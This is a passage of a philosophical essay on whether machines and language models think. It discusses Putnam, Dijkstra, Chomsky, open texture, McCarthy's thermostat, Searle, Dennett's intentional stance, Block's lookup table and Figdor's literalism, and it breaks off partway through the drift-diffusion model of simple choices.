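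Rogers Albritton, an American philosopher, replied to Putnam at the same symposium in December 1964. He had some sympathy with Wittgenstein's remark about an attitude towards a soul, but he thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He thought the idea of a robot with exactly our psychology took a good deal for granted about us. He was also inclined to reject Putnam's assumption that physics and chemistry can in principle explain whatever psychology explains about human action. He did not doubt that we might "helplessly" accept a robot as one of us, whatever such acceptance amounts to, if it met all these conditions and talked incessantly.

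Someone who can't help treating a machine as a companion hasn't decided to do so, and she may be mistaken. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* describes how ELIZA, an early chatbot, picked out key words from what people typed and turned them into questions and requests, which some users found therapeutic. It also discusses the work of the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who thought the main trouble with ELIZA was that it couldn't care about anything, since it had no needs or purposes. A user who learns how the program works may well stop confiding in it and give what she learned as her reason. So discoveries can be reasons for accepting or rejecting a machine, at least while there are still discoveries to make. Putnam's claim was about a robot whose psychology we know completely, and nobody knows a language model that well.

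### Submarines and aeroplanes

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave a shorter and better-known verdict than Putnam's. In *The threats to computing science* (1984), a conference talk in Texas, he called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The remark was an aside in a talk about foolish expectations of computers, in which he also criticized a company that advertised "Thought Processors".

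Dijkstra was saying that the question of whether machines can think doesn't matter to computing science. The version usually repeated, which Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* quotes, leaves out the word "relevant" and says only that the question is like asking whether submarines can swim. That makes it sound as if he had denied that there is a fact to discover. He didn't think people could talk about machines however they liked, either. In *Computing Science* he called treating inanimate objects as human "a symptom of professional immaturity", and he connected the habit with false hopes that wordy programming languages would make programming easy. *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, another of his talks, argues more generally that people plan for the future in old vocabulary that doesn't quite fit.

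The linguist Noam Chomsky denied that there is a fact to discover. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese with asking whether robots can murder or aeroplanes can fly. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact", where the decision is whether to extend a word metaphorically. A commenter quoted in the blog post *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013) says that Chomsky finds the same view in Turing. But Turing called the question of whether machines can think meaningless and predicted that people would come to speak differently. That is different from saying that they could make the answer true by deciding on it.

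The submarine comparison shows that people can describe the same facts differently without disagreeing. Russian has a verb that covers both swimming and sailing, while in English fish swim and ships sail. A Russian and an English engineer could use these words differently and agree about every detail of how a submarine moves. But people disagree about what language models do, whereas the comparison assumes that everyone knows what the machine does and only the word is in doubt. Nintil also points out that whether a submarine swims depends on how we define swimming. If it means pushing oneself through water by moving parts of one's body, submarines don't swim, and changing how we use the word wouldn't change how they move.

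Aeroplanes are a worse example for Chomsky's purpose. In 1900, people disagreed about whether a machine heavier than air could fly under its own power, and the Wright brothers answered them in 1903 by flying one, without anyone having to adopt a metaphor. An aeroplane's wings hold it up by pushing air downwards, as a gliding bird's do. "Fly" therefore has a sense, based on how things stay up, that covers birds and aeroplanes but not long jumpers. Whether a robot can murder isn't a matter of free choice either, because a murderer has to have intended something, and whether a robot can intend anything is part of what people disagree about.

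### If "thinking" works like "water"

Putnam's later theory of meaning gives the discovery view its best support, although he developed it for words like "water". In *Semantic Internalism*, Pietroski summarises Putnam's 1975 claim that the word "water" is tied to H2O, so nobody can correctly use "That is water" of a sample of anything else. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated as XYZ. A visitor who called it water would be wrong, and would have been just as wrong in 1750, before anyone on Earth could have told the difference.

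On this theory, speakers begin with standard samples of water, such as the stuff in rivers and rain. They mean the word "water" to apply to whatever has the same underlying nature, even if they don't yet know what that nature is. When chemists discover it, they also learn which things the word applied to all along.

"Thinking" might work in the same way. The standard cases would be people working out sums and routes, and perhaps some dogs and apes. If these cases share a hidden nature, a machine that has it thinks too. Jefferson and Turing would have been disagreeing about something real, though neither could yet say what it was. The lookup table would resemble a thinker but lack that nature, as fool's gold resembles gold.

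If "thinks" does name a hidden nature, that nature is more likely to be a way of being organised than a material. The course notes *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* report Putnam's view that if cats turned out to be robots sent from Mars, our word "cat" would still refer to them. Chomsky doubted that it is clear what we would say. But suppose it happened, and a cat is waiting by the fridge. If a Martian was steering it by radio, we would probably conclude that the Martian, not the cat, expected food. If the cat's own circuits did what we had believed its brain was doing, it would be strange to conclude that no cat had ever expected anything.

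That still leaves many candidates. All the standard thinkers have nerve cells, but they also have needs, memories, and some way of combining two facts to reach a third, and any of these could be the underlying nature of thinking. Samples of water also have many things in common, but chemists found one that explains most of the others, including why water boils and freezes as it does. Psychologists have no comparable explanation of thinking. Even the use of the word "water" does not always match chemistry. People call what flows in a muddy river "water" but not a cup of weak tea, though the tea can contain a larger share of H2O. Chomsky, as Pietroski explains, takes meanings to be internal to human minds, so he would not expect chemistry to settle what a word is true of.

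The word "jade" shows what may happen if the standard cases don't share a single nature. Jade is either jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, or nephrite, which contains calcium and magnesium. Both are tough and take a fine polish, and for a long time people who used the word didn't know that there were two minerals. The word still has meaning, since it distinguishes jade from marble, but hidden nature can't settle whether a third mineral counts. Some dealers sell serpentine as "new jade", and anyone who objects will have to argue that it is too soft.

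Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that nephrite and jadeite came to share the name "jade" partly by decision. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. In LaPorte's view, the earlier use of the word did not settle whether the new stone was jade, so people could have refused it the name without making a mistake.

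"Thinking" could turn out to name more than one process, as "jade" names two different minerals. Holding an opinion and working something out may be different processes that share a name because they usually occur together in people. Or working something out may itself be one process in mammals and another in octopuses. Psychologists could discover either of these things, so whether we have to decide what counts as thinking depends partly on what they find.

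### Cases nobody provided for

In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained why words leave such gaps. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat? Or suppose a metal passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Speakers have no rule for such cases because they never expected them. Waismann called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. We could make a vague word such as "bald" precise by setting a maximum number of hairs. "Gold" is already precise enough for every sample anyone has tested, but no definition can cover everything that might turn up.

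Not every surprise exposes a gap in a word's meaning. Europeans once believed that all swans were white, but when they saw black ones in Australia they had little trouble recognising them as swans. Open texture becomes a problem only when features that used to occur together no longer do. Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child had always supplied the egg as well. Once doctors could transfer one woman's embryo to another, people who knew every biological fact could still disagree about which of the two was the mother. Legislators had to choose, and under English law the mother is the woman who gives birth.

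Language models separate features of thinking in a similar way. In people, the ability to argue fluently comes with a body that can be hurt, opinions that last from one conversation to the next, and some interest in being right. Nobody who taught a child to use "think" had to say which of these mattered. But the case of the two women also shows that a gap in a word's meaning may leave little undecided. Everyone still agreed that the doctor wasn't the mother, and which woman had supplied the egg remained a matter of fact.

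### Changing a word without changing the subject

Philosophers now call the deliberate revision of concepts *conceptual engineering*. One model for it is Rudolf Carnap's 1950 account of replacing an inexact everyday concept with a better one. His example was "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that let them state more general truths about the animals it covered. Carnap said a new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple.

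P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this can change the subject. A physiology textbook won't help a man who wishes he understood the human heart. Someone who asks whether a machine thinks may feel just as badly served by the answer that it does, in a sense engineers have found fruitful. A new word, such as the one Mays proposed, avoids the objection only because it doesn't try to answer the old question.

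More recent writers disagree about what keeps a revised concept on the same subject. Sally Haslanger, whose work on gender and race did much to start the present debate, asks what we want a concept for. Michael Prinzing proposed in 2018 that a revised concept continues the old one if it serves the same function. Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), argues that people can keep talking about the same topic even as the things a word applies to change. He also doubts that anyone has much control over such changes, which fits Albritton's suspicion that we might accept robots helplessly.

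Prinzing's proposal is the most useful one here, provided that we describe the function narrowly enough. We use "thinks" partly to explain where an answer came from. If we used it only to pick out things that give good answers, the lookup table would qualify. When a colleague says that the bridge is closed, whether she worked this out from the detour signs or is repeating a rumour affects how far we trust her and what would change her mind. Whether a revised sense of "thinks" continues the old one or changes the subject depends on whether it still separates these cases in machines.

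### What a decision has to respect

Anyone who decides that a machine thinks has to treat like cases alike. If a language model counts as thinking because it gets from the premises of a puzzle to the answer step by step, then another model that does the same also counts, whoever made it. The first model doesn't meet this standard when it only repeats a memorised answer. Rosenberg applies the same principle to material and origin in passages quoted in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*. He argues that whether a rational being is made of protoplasm or metal should matter no more than its colour or size, and calls the contrary view "protoplasmic chauvinism". His opponents can accept the principle and deny that the cases are alike, but then they have to explain why the difference matters to thinking.

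People who extend a word also have to keep the inferences that make it useful. Ziff said that robots might take things but would not literally borrow them. Borrowing a book means owing it back, so "the robot borrowed my book" means very little if nobody owes me the book. Similarly, if a machine has worked out that the bridge is closed, it must have relied on evidence, and would have reached a different answer if that evidence had been different. We expect a person who has been thinking all day to be tired, but we could drop that inference for machines and still explain their answers in the same way.

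The practical consequences depend on what we decide to grant the machine. *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (National Humanities Center, 2011) uses the example of C3PO, the talking robot from *Star Wars*. If it called everyone "Luke", we would treat its words as noise. But its reports match what it detects and its announcements match what it does, so we would be much worse off if we ignored them. Trusting a machine's reports is a fairly small commitment compared with counting it as a person, which for Rosenberg means that nobody may buy it, sell it, lock it in a cage at will or shoot it. Companies that sell access to language models could not consistently continue if they decided that the models were persons in this sense. They could still say that the models think, because people buy and sell dogs while believing that dogs think.

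It would be a mistake to infer whether a machine thinks from the consequences of saying that it does. A company might deny that its model thinks because it fears new legal duties, or claim that it does because the claim attracts customers. Neither motive affects how the model reaches its answers. The company that advertised "Thought Processors" had chosen a word, but it told customers nothing about what they were buying unless its machines worked something out where other machines did not.

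## Can "thinking" be applied so widely that it says nothing?

An advertiser who called every machine a thinker would tell customers nothing about any of them. Some philosophers suspect that anyone who applies mental words to machines ends up in the same position. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Mental words apply wherever someone can give a mental description.
2. Someone can give a mental description of anything.
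3. A word that is true of everything in a domain distinguishes nothing there.
4. So mental words distinguish nothing.

A stone on a hillside seems to support the second premise. I can say that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, and nothing it does will prove me wrong. The third premise is hard to deny. So if some machines think and the word still has a use, either an available mental description is not enough for a mental word to apply, or some things fit no mental description.

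### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, is the usual target of this argument. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, off when it is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about other subjects, such as the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. He also doesn't require it to understand the concept "too cold", because the words belong to our language, not the thermostat's.

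McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy. But he thought a very simple case makes it clearer what we do when we ascribe beliefs to anything. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) compared including thermostats among things with beliefs to including 0 and 1 in the number system, although nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a single thing.

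John McCarthy found mental words more helpful when something broke. His house had several thermostats, and one day it was too hot upstairs. He could explain this by supposing that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the room was cold, or that the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, which kept a controller from turning off the hot water. Similarly, if a large shared computer won't run someone's program, it might believe that he has used up his quota or has just had a turn. A repairer can test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

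McCarthy did not accept the first premise of the emptiness argument. He thought we have to judge ascribed beliefs as a set. The set should include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, change sensibly as new information arrives, be fairly consistent, and make the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way to reach its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. A stone does nothing, so an empty set explains its behaviour perfectly, and we should ascribe no beliefs to it. McCarthy also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complicated than thermostats.

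McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a code. A short coded message can have several sensible readings, but a long one almost never does. Any mental description fits a stone, because a stone does so little that needs explaining, but a mental description of a busy computer system will soon fail to match its behavior unless it is at least partly true. We also have to find out whether such descriptions are useful. In a letter to Putnam, McCarthy (1979) remarked that it is fruitless to ask what a mountain range is for, but that we know this from experience and could not have settled it in advance.

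So the second premise is true only if any story at all counts as a mental description. But McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs only compares one set of beliefs with another, never with a description that doesn't mention beliefs. This lets a thermostat count as having beliefs, because an empty set of beliefs can't explain why it turns the heat on. A rule about switches can explain that without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy correctly pointed out that the three beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, but the switching rule stays the same too.

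### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the paper that introduced the Chinese room, Searle (1980) ridiculed McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He argued that a science of the mind has to separate mental systems from non-mental ones by a difference "intrinsic to the systems". Otherwise anyone could treat people as non-mental and hurricanes as mental. Even the stomach, he noted, processes information if we choose to describe it that way. If "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense that our children do, then the mind is everywhere, and a theory that allows this can't explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

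Searle broadened McCarthy's claim. McCarthy had said that most machines *capable of solving problems* seem to have beliefs, but Searle took this to include the telephone, the tape recorder and the light switch. McCarthy answered that he had never held the "pantheistic" view that all machinery believes things.

Searle also asked what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, the kind that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He said he was not arguing against McCarthy here. He thought psychology starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that says otherwise is false. I find this convincing about thermostats. It would be much less convincing about an octopus or a chess program, because nobody can take the answer for granted in those cases.

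The second condition for a distinguishing sense, an intrinsic difference, is harder for McCarthy to meet. He replied that we can usefully ascribe beliefs only to systems about which someone's knowledge "can best be expressed" in that way. For example, we can tell a child that if she holds a candle under the thermostat, she will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. The child learns something from this, but an engineer who already knows the switching rule does not, even though the thermostat is the same. If it has beliefs for the child and none for the engineer, then "believes", like "weed", does not mark an intrinsic difference. McCarthy could say that only the usefulness of the description varies, not its truth, but then he needs to say what makes it true.

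John McCarthy has a good answer to the charge that such ascriptions are empty. He insisted that an ascription must distinguish a machine's present state from its other states, or from the states of other machines. Everything has a temperature, but being told that a brick is at 300 degrees may still be informative. Similarly, even if every thermostat believes something, "believes that the room is too cold" is true of only some thermostats at a given moment.

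This keeps the word from being empty, but the word may not mean the same thing for a thermostat as for a person. A man who believes that the room is too cold may put on a jumper, blame his landlord or wonder whether he is ill. A thermostat that "believes" the room is too cold just closes a switch. If the word marks only the difference between a low reading and a high one, it can distinguish one thermostat from another, but not in the way it distinguishes people.

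### Predicting by aims

Dennett tried to say when a mental description is more than a manner of speaking. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, she works out what its parts will do from their physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, she ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent. She decides what it ought to believe about the position and what it wants, such as to keep its pieces and win, and predicts that it will make the most reasonable move.

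These methods don't give equally good value for every machine.

| Method | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stance | Easy enough: follow the parts as they warm up | Hopeless in practice: far too many parts |
| Design stance | One switching rule predicts everything it does | Possible in principle, but the calculation is very long |
| Intentional stance | Gives the same predictions as the rule | Often gives a good guess at the move within seconds |

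Suppose the program considers 30 moves at each turn and looks four turns ahead, counting both players' turns. It then has to examine 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 positions. Someone working through the same calculation on paper, at one position per second, would need more than nine days without sleep to predict a single move, and real programs examine far more positions. A person playing against the program may see almost at once that it won't take the knight, because it would lose a rook. Talking about a thermostat's beliefs doesn't help her in this way, since she can already predict everything it will do from its rule.

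The intentional stance lets me predict some things about how a chess program will play, but not every move. If the program is much stronger than I am, I often can't tell which move is best, so I can't tell what it will play. I can still predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing and that it will beat me.

It also doesn't follow that the program has much of a mind. Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial". McCarthy thought Dennett was still too generous to it, because the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and that White might put pressure on it.

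In 1971, Dennett left open whether the computer really had beliefs, and claimed only that we can predict it by ascribing them. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This contradicts the first premise of the emptiness argument, because the description has to predict the system's behaviour. His example of a failure is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The description fails because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up its beliefs to fit.

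In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers another way to exclude the thermostat. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different senses, and no single chemical mechanism produces exactly those behaviours. We can see what they have in common only by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some. By contrast, one mechanism produces everything the thermostat does to reach its goal. Bennett's condition fills the gap in McCarthy's rules because it compares the mental description with one that doesn't mention beliefs.

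Prediction may still seem to depend on the predictor, since a being who could track every particle in the chess computer would not need to ask what it wanted. Dennett replies, in a passage on a Lancaster University page called *The intentional stance*, that human affairs contain patterns that persist despite a great deal of physical variation, and that we describe these patterns when we talk about beliefs and desires. Someone who could predict only by calculating particles would be amazed that our predictions kept coming true.

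The same is true of chess programs. Two programs with different code, on different computers, may both refuse the knight because taking it would lose them a rook. A being who followed only the electric currents could predict both refusals without noticing that they had anything in common. I think this meets most of Searle's demand, because the pattern is in the machines whether or not anyone uses it, and choosing a stance can't put it there. Dennett's example of a bad strategy is astrology. If birth dates predicted how some people behaved, we could call those people "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows, no such people exist.

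Dennett said that the strategy works even for lightning, as well as for animals and computers. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Describing lightning this way may help someone protect a water pump, but it yields very few predictions, because the description includes only one desire and no learning from being tricked. "Voluminously" is therefore an important word in Dennett's definition of a believer, though it leaves open how many predictions are enough.

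### Is a graded word an empty word?

Dennett's definition has no sharp boundary, but a word that applies in degrees can still be informative, even if some people will suspect otherwise. Every stone has some weight, and "heavy" still distinguishes some stones from others. *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (McCarthy, 1983) answers the question of whether machines think with "Yes, but not much at present", which is informative if there is something that machines do only a little of.

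Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English stories well, French ones less well, German ones still less, and Chinese ones not at all. He thought a computer's understanding, like a car's, was "zero" rather than partial. A scale can include zero, so someone who accepts degrees of thinking doesn't have to find a little of it in everything.

McCarthy's comparison with numbers gives his view less support than it seems to. Zero is useful in arithmetic, but a woman with zero children is not a mother to any degree. Similarly, a general theory of belief could include the thermostat as its simplest case even if the thermostat doesn't believe anything in the ordinary sense. If McCarthy thinks the thermostat is more like 1 than 0, he needs to say what it has that counts as a belief.

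Thinking can also be measured on more than one scale. A chess program may look further ahead than any dog, but only in chess, while a dog can use what it knows about doors, dinner and its owner's moods in many different situations. It may be silly to ask which of them thinks more without saying whether we mean how far ahead it looks or how many kinds of situations it can handle. McCarthy (1983) proposed to treat mental qualities "piecemeal" for a similar reason. He argued that if we put most of the human mind into the definition of having a mind, the machines of his day would have none, and we would lose whatever our ordinary psychology could have told us about them.

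I agree with him about the method, provided that each piece has its own standard. If a machine is good at planning routes, for example, we may say that it works out routes. We can't call it a thinker in general on that basis without showing that it meets the other standards too.

### Too narrow or too wide

Functionalists have to decide how much detail to include in the definition of a mental state's role. Ned Block argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this creates a dilemma. A very detailed definition excludes creatures that have minds but differ from us, a problem he called *chauvinism*. If the definition omits most of the detail, it includes things that lack minds, which he called *liberalism*.

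A theory that defines thinking partly by a system's inputs and outputs can exclude too much or include too much. If it specifies light on a retina and movements of the hands, it excludes an octopus, which has no hands, and a person who has lost hers. If it specifies only that certain inputs lead to certain states and outputs, without saying what kind they are, it may include a national economy. Block imagined a rich man who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its credits and debits in the same pattern as the states of a mind, but few people would conclude that the economy was then thinking.

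A theory can also be wrong about what happens inside a system. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines that we trade, exchange journals and watch films with Martians, then learn that their minds work differently from ours, as though an engineer had made a series of different choices. Perhaps we draw conclusions directly from English sentences, while they first translate each sentence into a logical notation. Block calls refusing to consider them intelligent for this reason "crude human chauvinism".

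To show how a theory might be too liberal, Block described a robot whose brain is an army of people, each carrying out one instruction from a table that describes a human mind. He thought it doubtful that the robot had any mental life of its own. William Lycan replied that if we shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a real brain, the molecules moving around us would not look much like thinking either. Block accepted that this comparison changes people's intuitions about the robot, but warned against relying on such intuitions without asking where they come from. So it is not always obvious when a theory has classified something wrongly. The Martians and the thermostat are better tests than the army because few people have doubts about them unless they are already defending a theory.

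There could be a right amount of detail for a functionalist theory despite Block's dilemma. Mapmakers also have to choose between showing too much and too little, and they make good maps. But they know whether a map is for walkers or pilots, while functionalists have to say which details matter to thinking and why. If they just adjust the theory until it classifies cases the way they wanted, it can't help anyone decide a disputed case.

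### The table of ready-made replies

The conversing lookup table comes from Block, who described it in full in 1981 to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever, so his argument applies to thinking.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one of the two always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, their machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster",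 even though its replies make sense whatever the judge types.

The machine is a problem for Dennett's definition of a believer. Suppose I tell it that I can't eat nuts, and ten minutes later ask for a cake recipe. If I treat it as a person who remembers what I said and wants to help, I will correctly predict that the recipe has no nuts in it. I could make thousands of such predictions. By Dennett's 1981 standard, the machine believes that I can't eat nuts, but it doesn't reason from my allergy to the recipe, because a programmer did that before the conversation began.

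Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. This view rules out one way of producing sensible answers without requiring any particular one, so the Martians can still count as intelligent. Block thought the table lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admitted that he couldn't say much more about what richness is. He didn't think he needed to, since we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

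Block thought the machine would be just as stupid if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, so the programmers' intelligence is not what disqualifies it.

### How big would it be?

If each remark is 100 symbols long and uses an alphabet of 27 symbols, the letters and a space, there are 27^100 possible remarks, or about 1.4 × 10^143. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with a reply to every possible opening remark would need about 10^63 entries for each atom. If the judge makes ten remarks, there are more than 10^1431 possible sequences.

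Most of these remarks are gibberish, though a sensible person can reply to gibberish too. Block's own estimate counts only meaningful sentences. He arbitrarily assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He also described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which reduces the total to 10^750, still far too many to store.

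Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He argued that a machine can refute such a claim even if it could never be built, as long as its existence would involve no contradiction. This seems right, since an imagined tidy bachelor is enough to refute the claim that being a bachelor is the same as being an untidy man.

Another objection, which Block credited to Dennett, is that intelligence may be the ability to give sensible replies without an explosion in the amount of searching or storage needed. The table would then fail because of its size, and we could again judge a machine by what it can do. But Block pointed out that this definition also sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, so accepting it means conceding his main point. A strict version might also exclude humans, whose minds may only postpone such an explosion for long enough to get through a lifetime.

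Block considered the objection that people had always judged intelligence by behaviour, so he had simply given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answered with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that in effect they play each other. Anyone who sees his games will think him brilliant until she learns how he does it, and will then take back what she said. She won't have changed the meaning of any word, because the ordinary idea of intelligence has always allowed that a good performance can mislead us.

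*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. The reply has some force, because Block's machine responds only to typed text and couldn't detect that I had left the room for ten minutes and come back. But Block argued that a larger table could in principle cover everything a person can see, hear and do, because senses with finite resolution can receive only finitely many sequences of signals in a given time. A robot that ran on such a table might ask where I had been, but it would still only be looking up its response.

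Block was less sure how far the restriction should go. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. He was inclined to say that it only computes the paths of particles and doesn't think your thoughts, but he admitted that he had not shown this. The table is a much clearer example of a system that doesn't think, because it has nothing corresponding to the steps you take between question and answer, while the particle computer has something for each of them.

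By the same calculation, no machine that could actually be built can store a reply to everything, so one that answers a huge range of new questions well must produce most of its answers by some shorter method. This doesn't prove that it thinks. ELIZA's method was also short, and Block suggested that a limited table plus some such tricks might do about as well as a bored human being. But such tricks tend to fail when the questions get harder or more varied, and we can test for those failures. Voluminous prediction is therefore good evidence that a real machine is doing more than looking up replies or using simple tricks, though thinking can't consist of such prediction.

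### A standard that retreats

The opposite fault is to stop calling any task "thinking" once a machine masters it. Many people once thought that only a thinker could play chess really well. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it became common to say that chess was only calculation. If someone says the same about each new task as soon as a machine can do it, "thinking" comes to mean "whatever machines can't do yet".

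Used like this, the word is never true of a machine, so it is as uninformative about machines as a word that is true of all of them. This use also fails the condition that the difference between what thinks and what doesn't must lie in the things themselves. A clerk who multiplied 4,871 by 36 on paper in 1900 was working something out. If sums stopped counting as thinking when machines learned to do them, a clerk who does the same sum on paper today isn't thinking, even though nothing about the clerk or the method has changed.

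Sometimes we are right to withdraw the word "thinking", as we do with Jones. When we learn how a machine gets its answers, we can ask whether we would also withdraw the word from a person who got them that way. We would withdraw it from a student who had memorised the answers, but not from one who followed the rules of long multiplication. So the fact that a program only followed rules isn't enough to show that it wasn't thinking.

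Searle's test is stricter. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like us, and we knew nothing more about it, we would find it irresistible to suppose that it had a mind. But he thought we would drop that assumption if we could explain the robot's behaviour without it, especially if we knew that the robot ran a formal program. Neuroscientists may one day explain every movement I make without mentioning my beliefs, but I would still expect to have beliefs. Searle treats the robot differently because he thinks brains have causal powers that programs lack. So his argument depends on those powers, and not on whether we can explain the robot's behaviour.

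McCarthy refused in advance to answer anyone who says that a machine has no mental qualities "unless it also does X". I understand his impatience, but some demands of this kind are fair. If a machine is said to believe that I can't eat nuts, it is reasonable to ask whether it also leaves them out of biscuits it makes for me, as we would expect of a person. Jefferson's demand for a sonnet was harder to justify as a test of thinking in general, since many people who think have never written one and couldn't.

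## Do mental words keep their meaning when science extends them?

Biologists write in scientific journals that cells remember, plants decide and neurons prefer one stimulus to another. In the book review *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova quotes the botanist Anthony Trewavas, who calls the root cap, the tissue covering the tip of a root, "an example of plant consciousness or awareness". These scientists have usually measured something, and they chose the word because it seemed to fit what they found. If "decides" means the same for a fly as for a person, at least one mental word already keeps its meaning across a large physical difference.

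### What "neurons decide" could mean

The American philosopher Carrie Figdor published *Pieces of Mind* in 2018. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post about the book, she writes that scientists describe the slime moulds they study as having preferences and the bacteria they study as conversing. She considers four ways to read such sentences.

| Reading of "neurons decide" | What it claims | Figdor's response |
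|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | The sentence breaks the rules for using "decide", so it has no meaning | New evidence has changed the rules |
| Metaphor | Neurons only resemble things that decide | Tests for metaphor are inconclusive unless we assume that "decide" is about people |
| Technical or weakened sense | "Decide" names something different in neurons, or a feebler version of what people do | Nobody has justified the difference without assuming it |
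| Literal sense | "Decide" names the same thing in neurons and in people | She defends this view |

Bennett and Hacker, who apply mental words only to whole animals, hold the nonsense view. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, reports that Figdor attributes the metaphor view to Searle and Wilfrid Sellars. But Figdor considers the technical view her strongest rival. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she compares people who call a fly's decision a weakened form of decision to someone who thinks a mantis shrimp's vision must be inferior to ours because it is different.

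A word we learned from people need not have people as its standard. We can say that shrimps see, for example, because we know what vision does, and shrimps and people both use light to find out what is around them. To extend the argument to "decides", we need to know what deciding does and whether a neuron does it.

Figdor's view is also more modest than it sounds. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she claims that these sentences use mental words in their ordinary sense and can be true or false, but not that they are true. Her view allows that the science may be bad and that perhaps only people decide anything. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, she argues that we should take the sentences literally by default. That default seems weak, since biologists also write that an enzyme "recognises" a molecule, and most would happily write "binds to" instead. Her case therefore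 depends heavily on her evidence.

### The equation for a simple choice

Figdor relies mainly on mathematical models that scientists developed for people and then applied to other creatures. Her best example is the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff adapted in 1978 from earlier work in statistics. Suppose a woman watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to press one key if they are drifting to the right and another if they are drifting to the left. The evidence is noisy, so she collects it for a while before she answers. The model describes this with one equation and two boundaries:

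dx = v dt + σ dW

Here *x* is her running total of evidence, with evidence for "right" counted as positive and evidence for "left" as negative. It starts at 0 if she has no bias. During a very short time *dt*, the total changes by *dx*. The steady part of this change depends on the drift rate *v*, which is the average strength of the evidence. The random part depends on *dW*, a chance step with variance *dt* that is as likely to be up as down, and on *σ*, which sets the size of the noise. She answers "right" when *x* reaches an upper boundary *a*, and "left" when it reaches a lower boundary −*a*. The model also adds some time for seeing the dots and pressing the key.

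If the dots really are drifting to the right, her chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/σ²)). Her average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(va/σ²), where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. With *σ* set to 1 and arbitrary units of time, the formulas give these results:

| Choice | v | a | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
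| Hard | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Easy, with more caution | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

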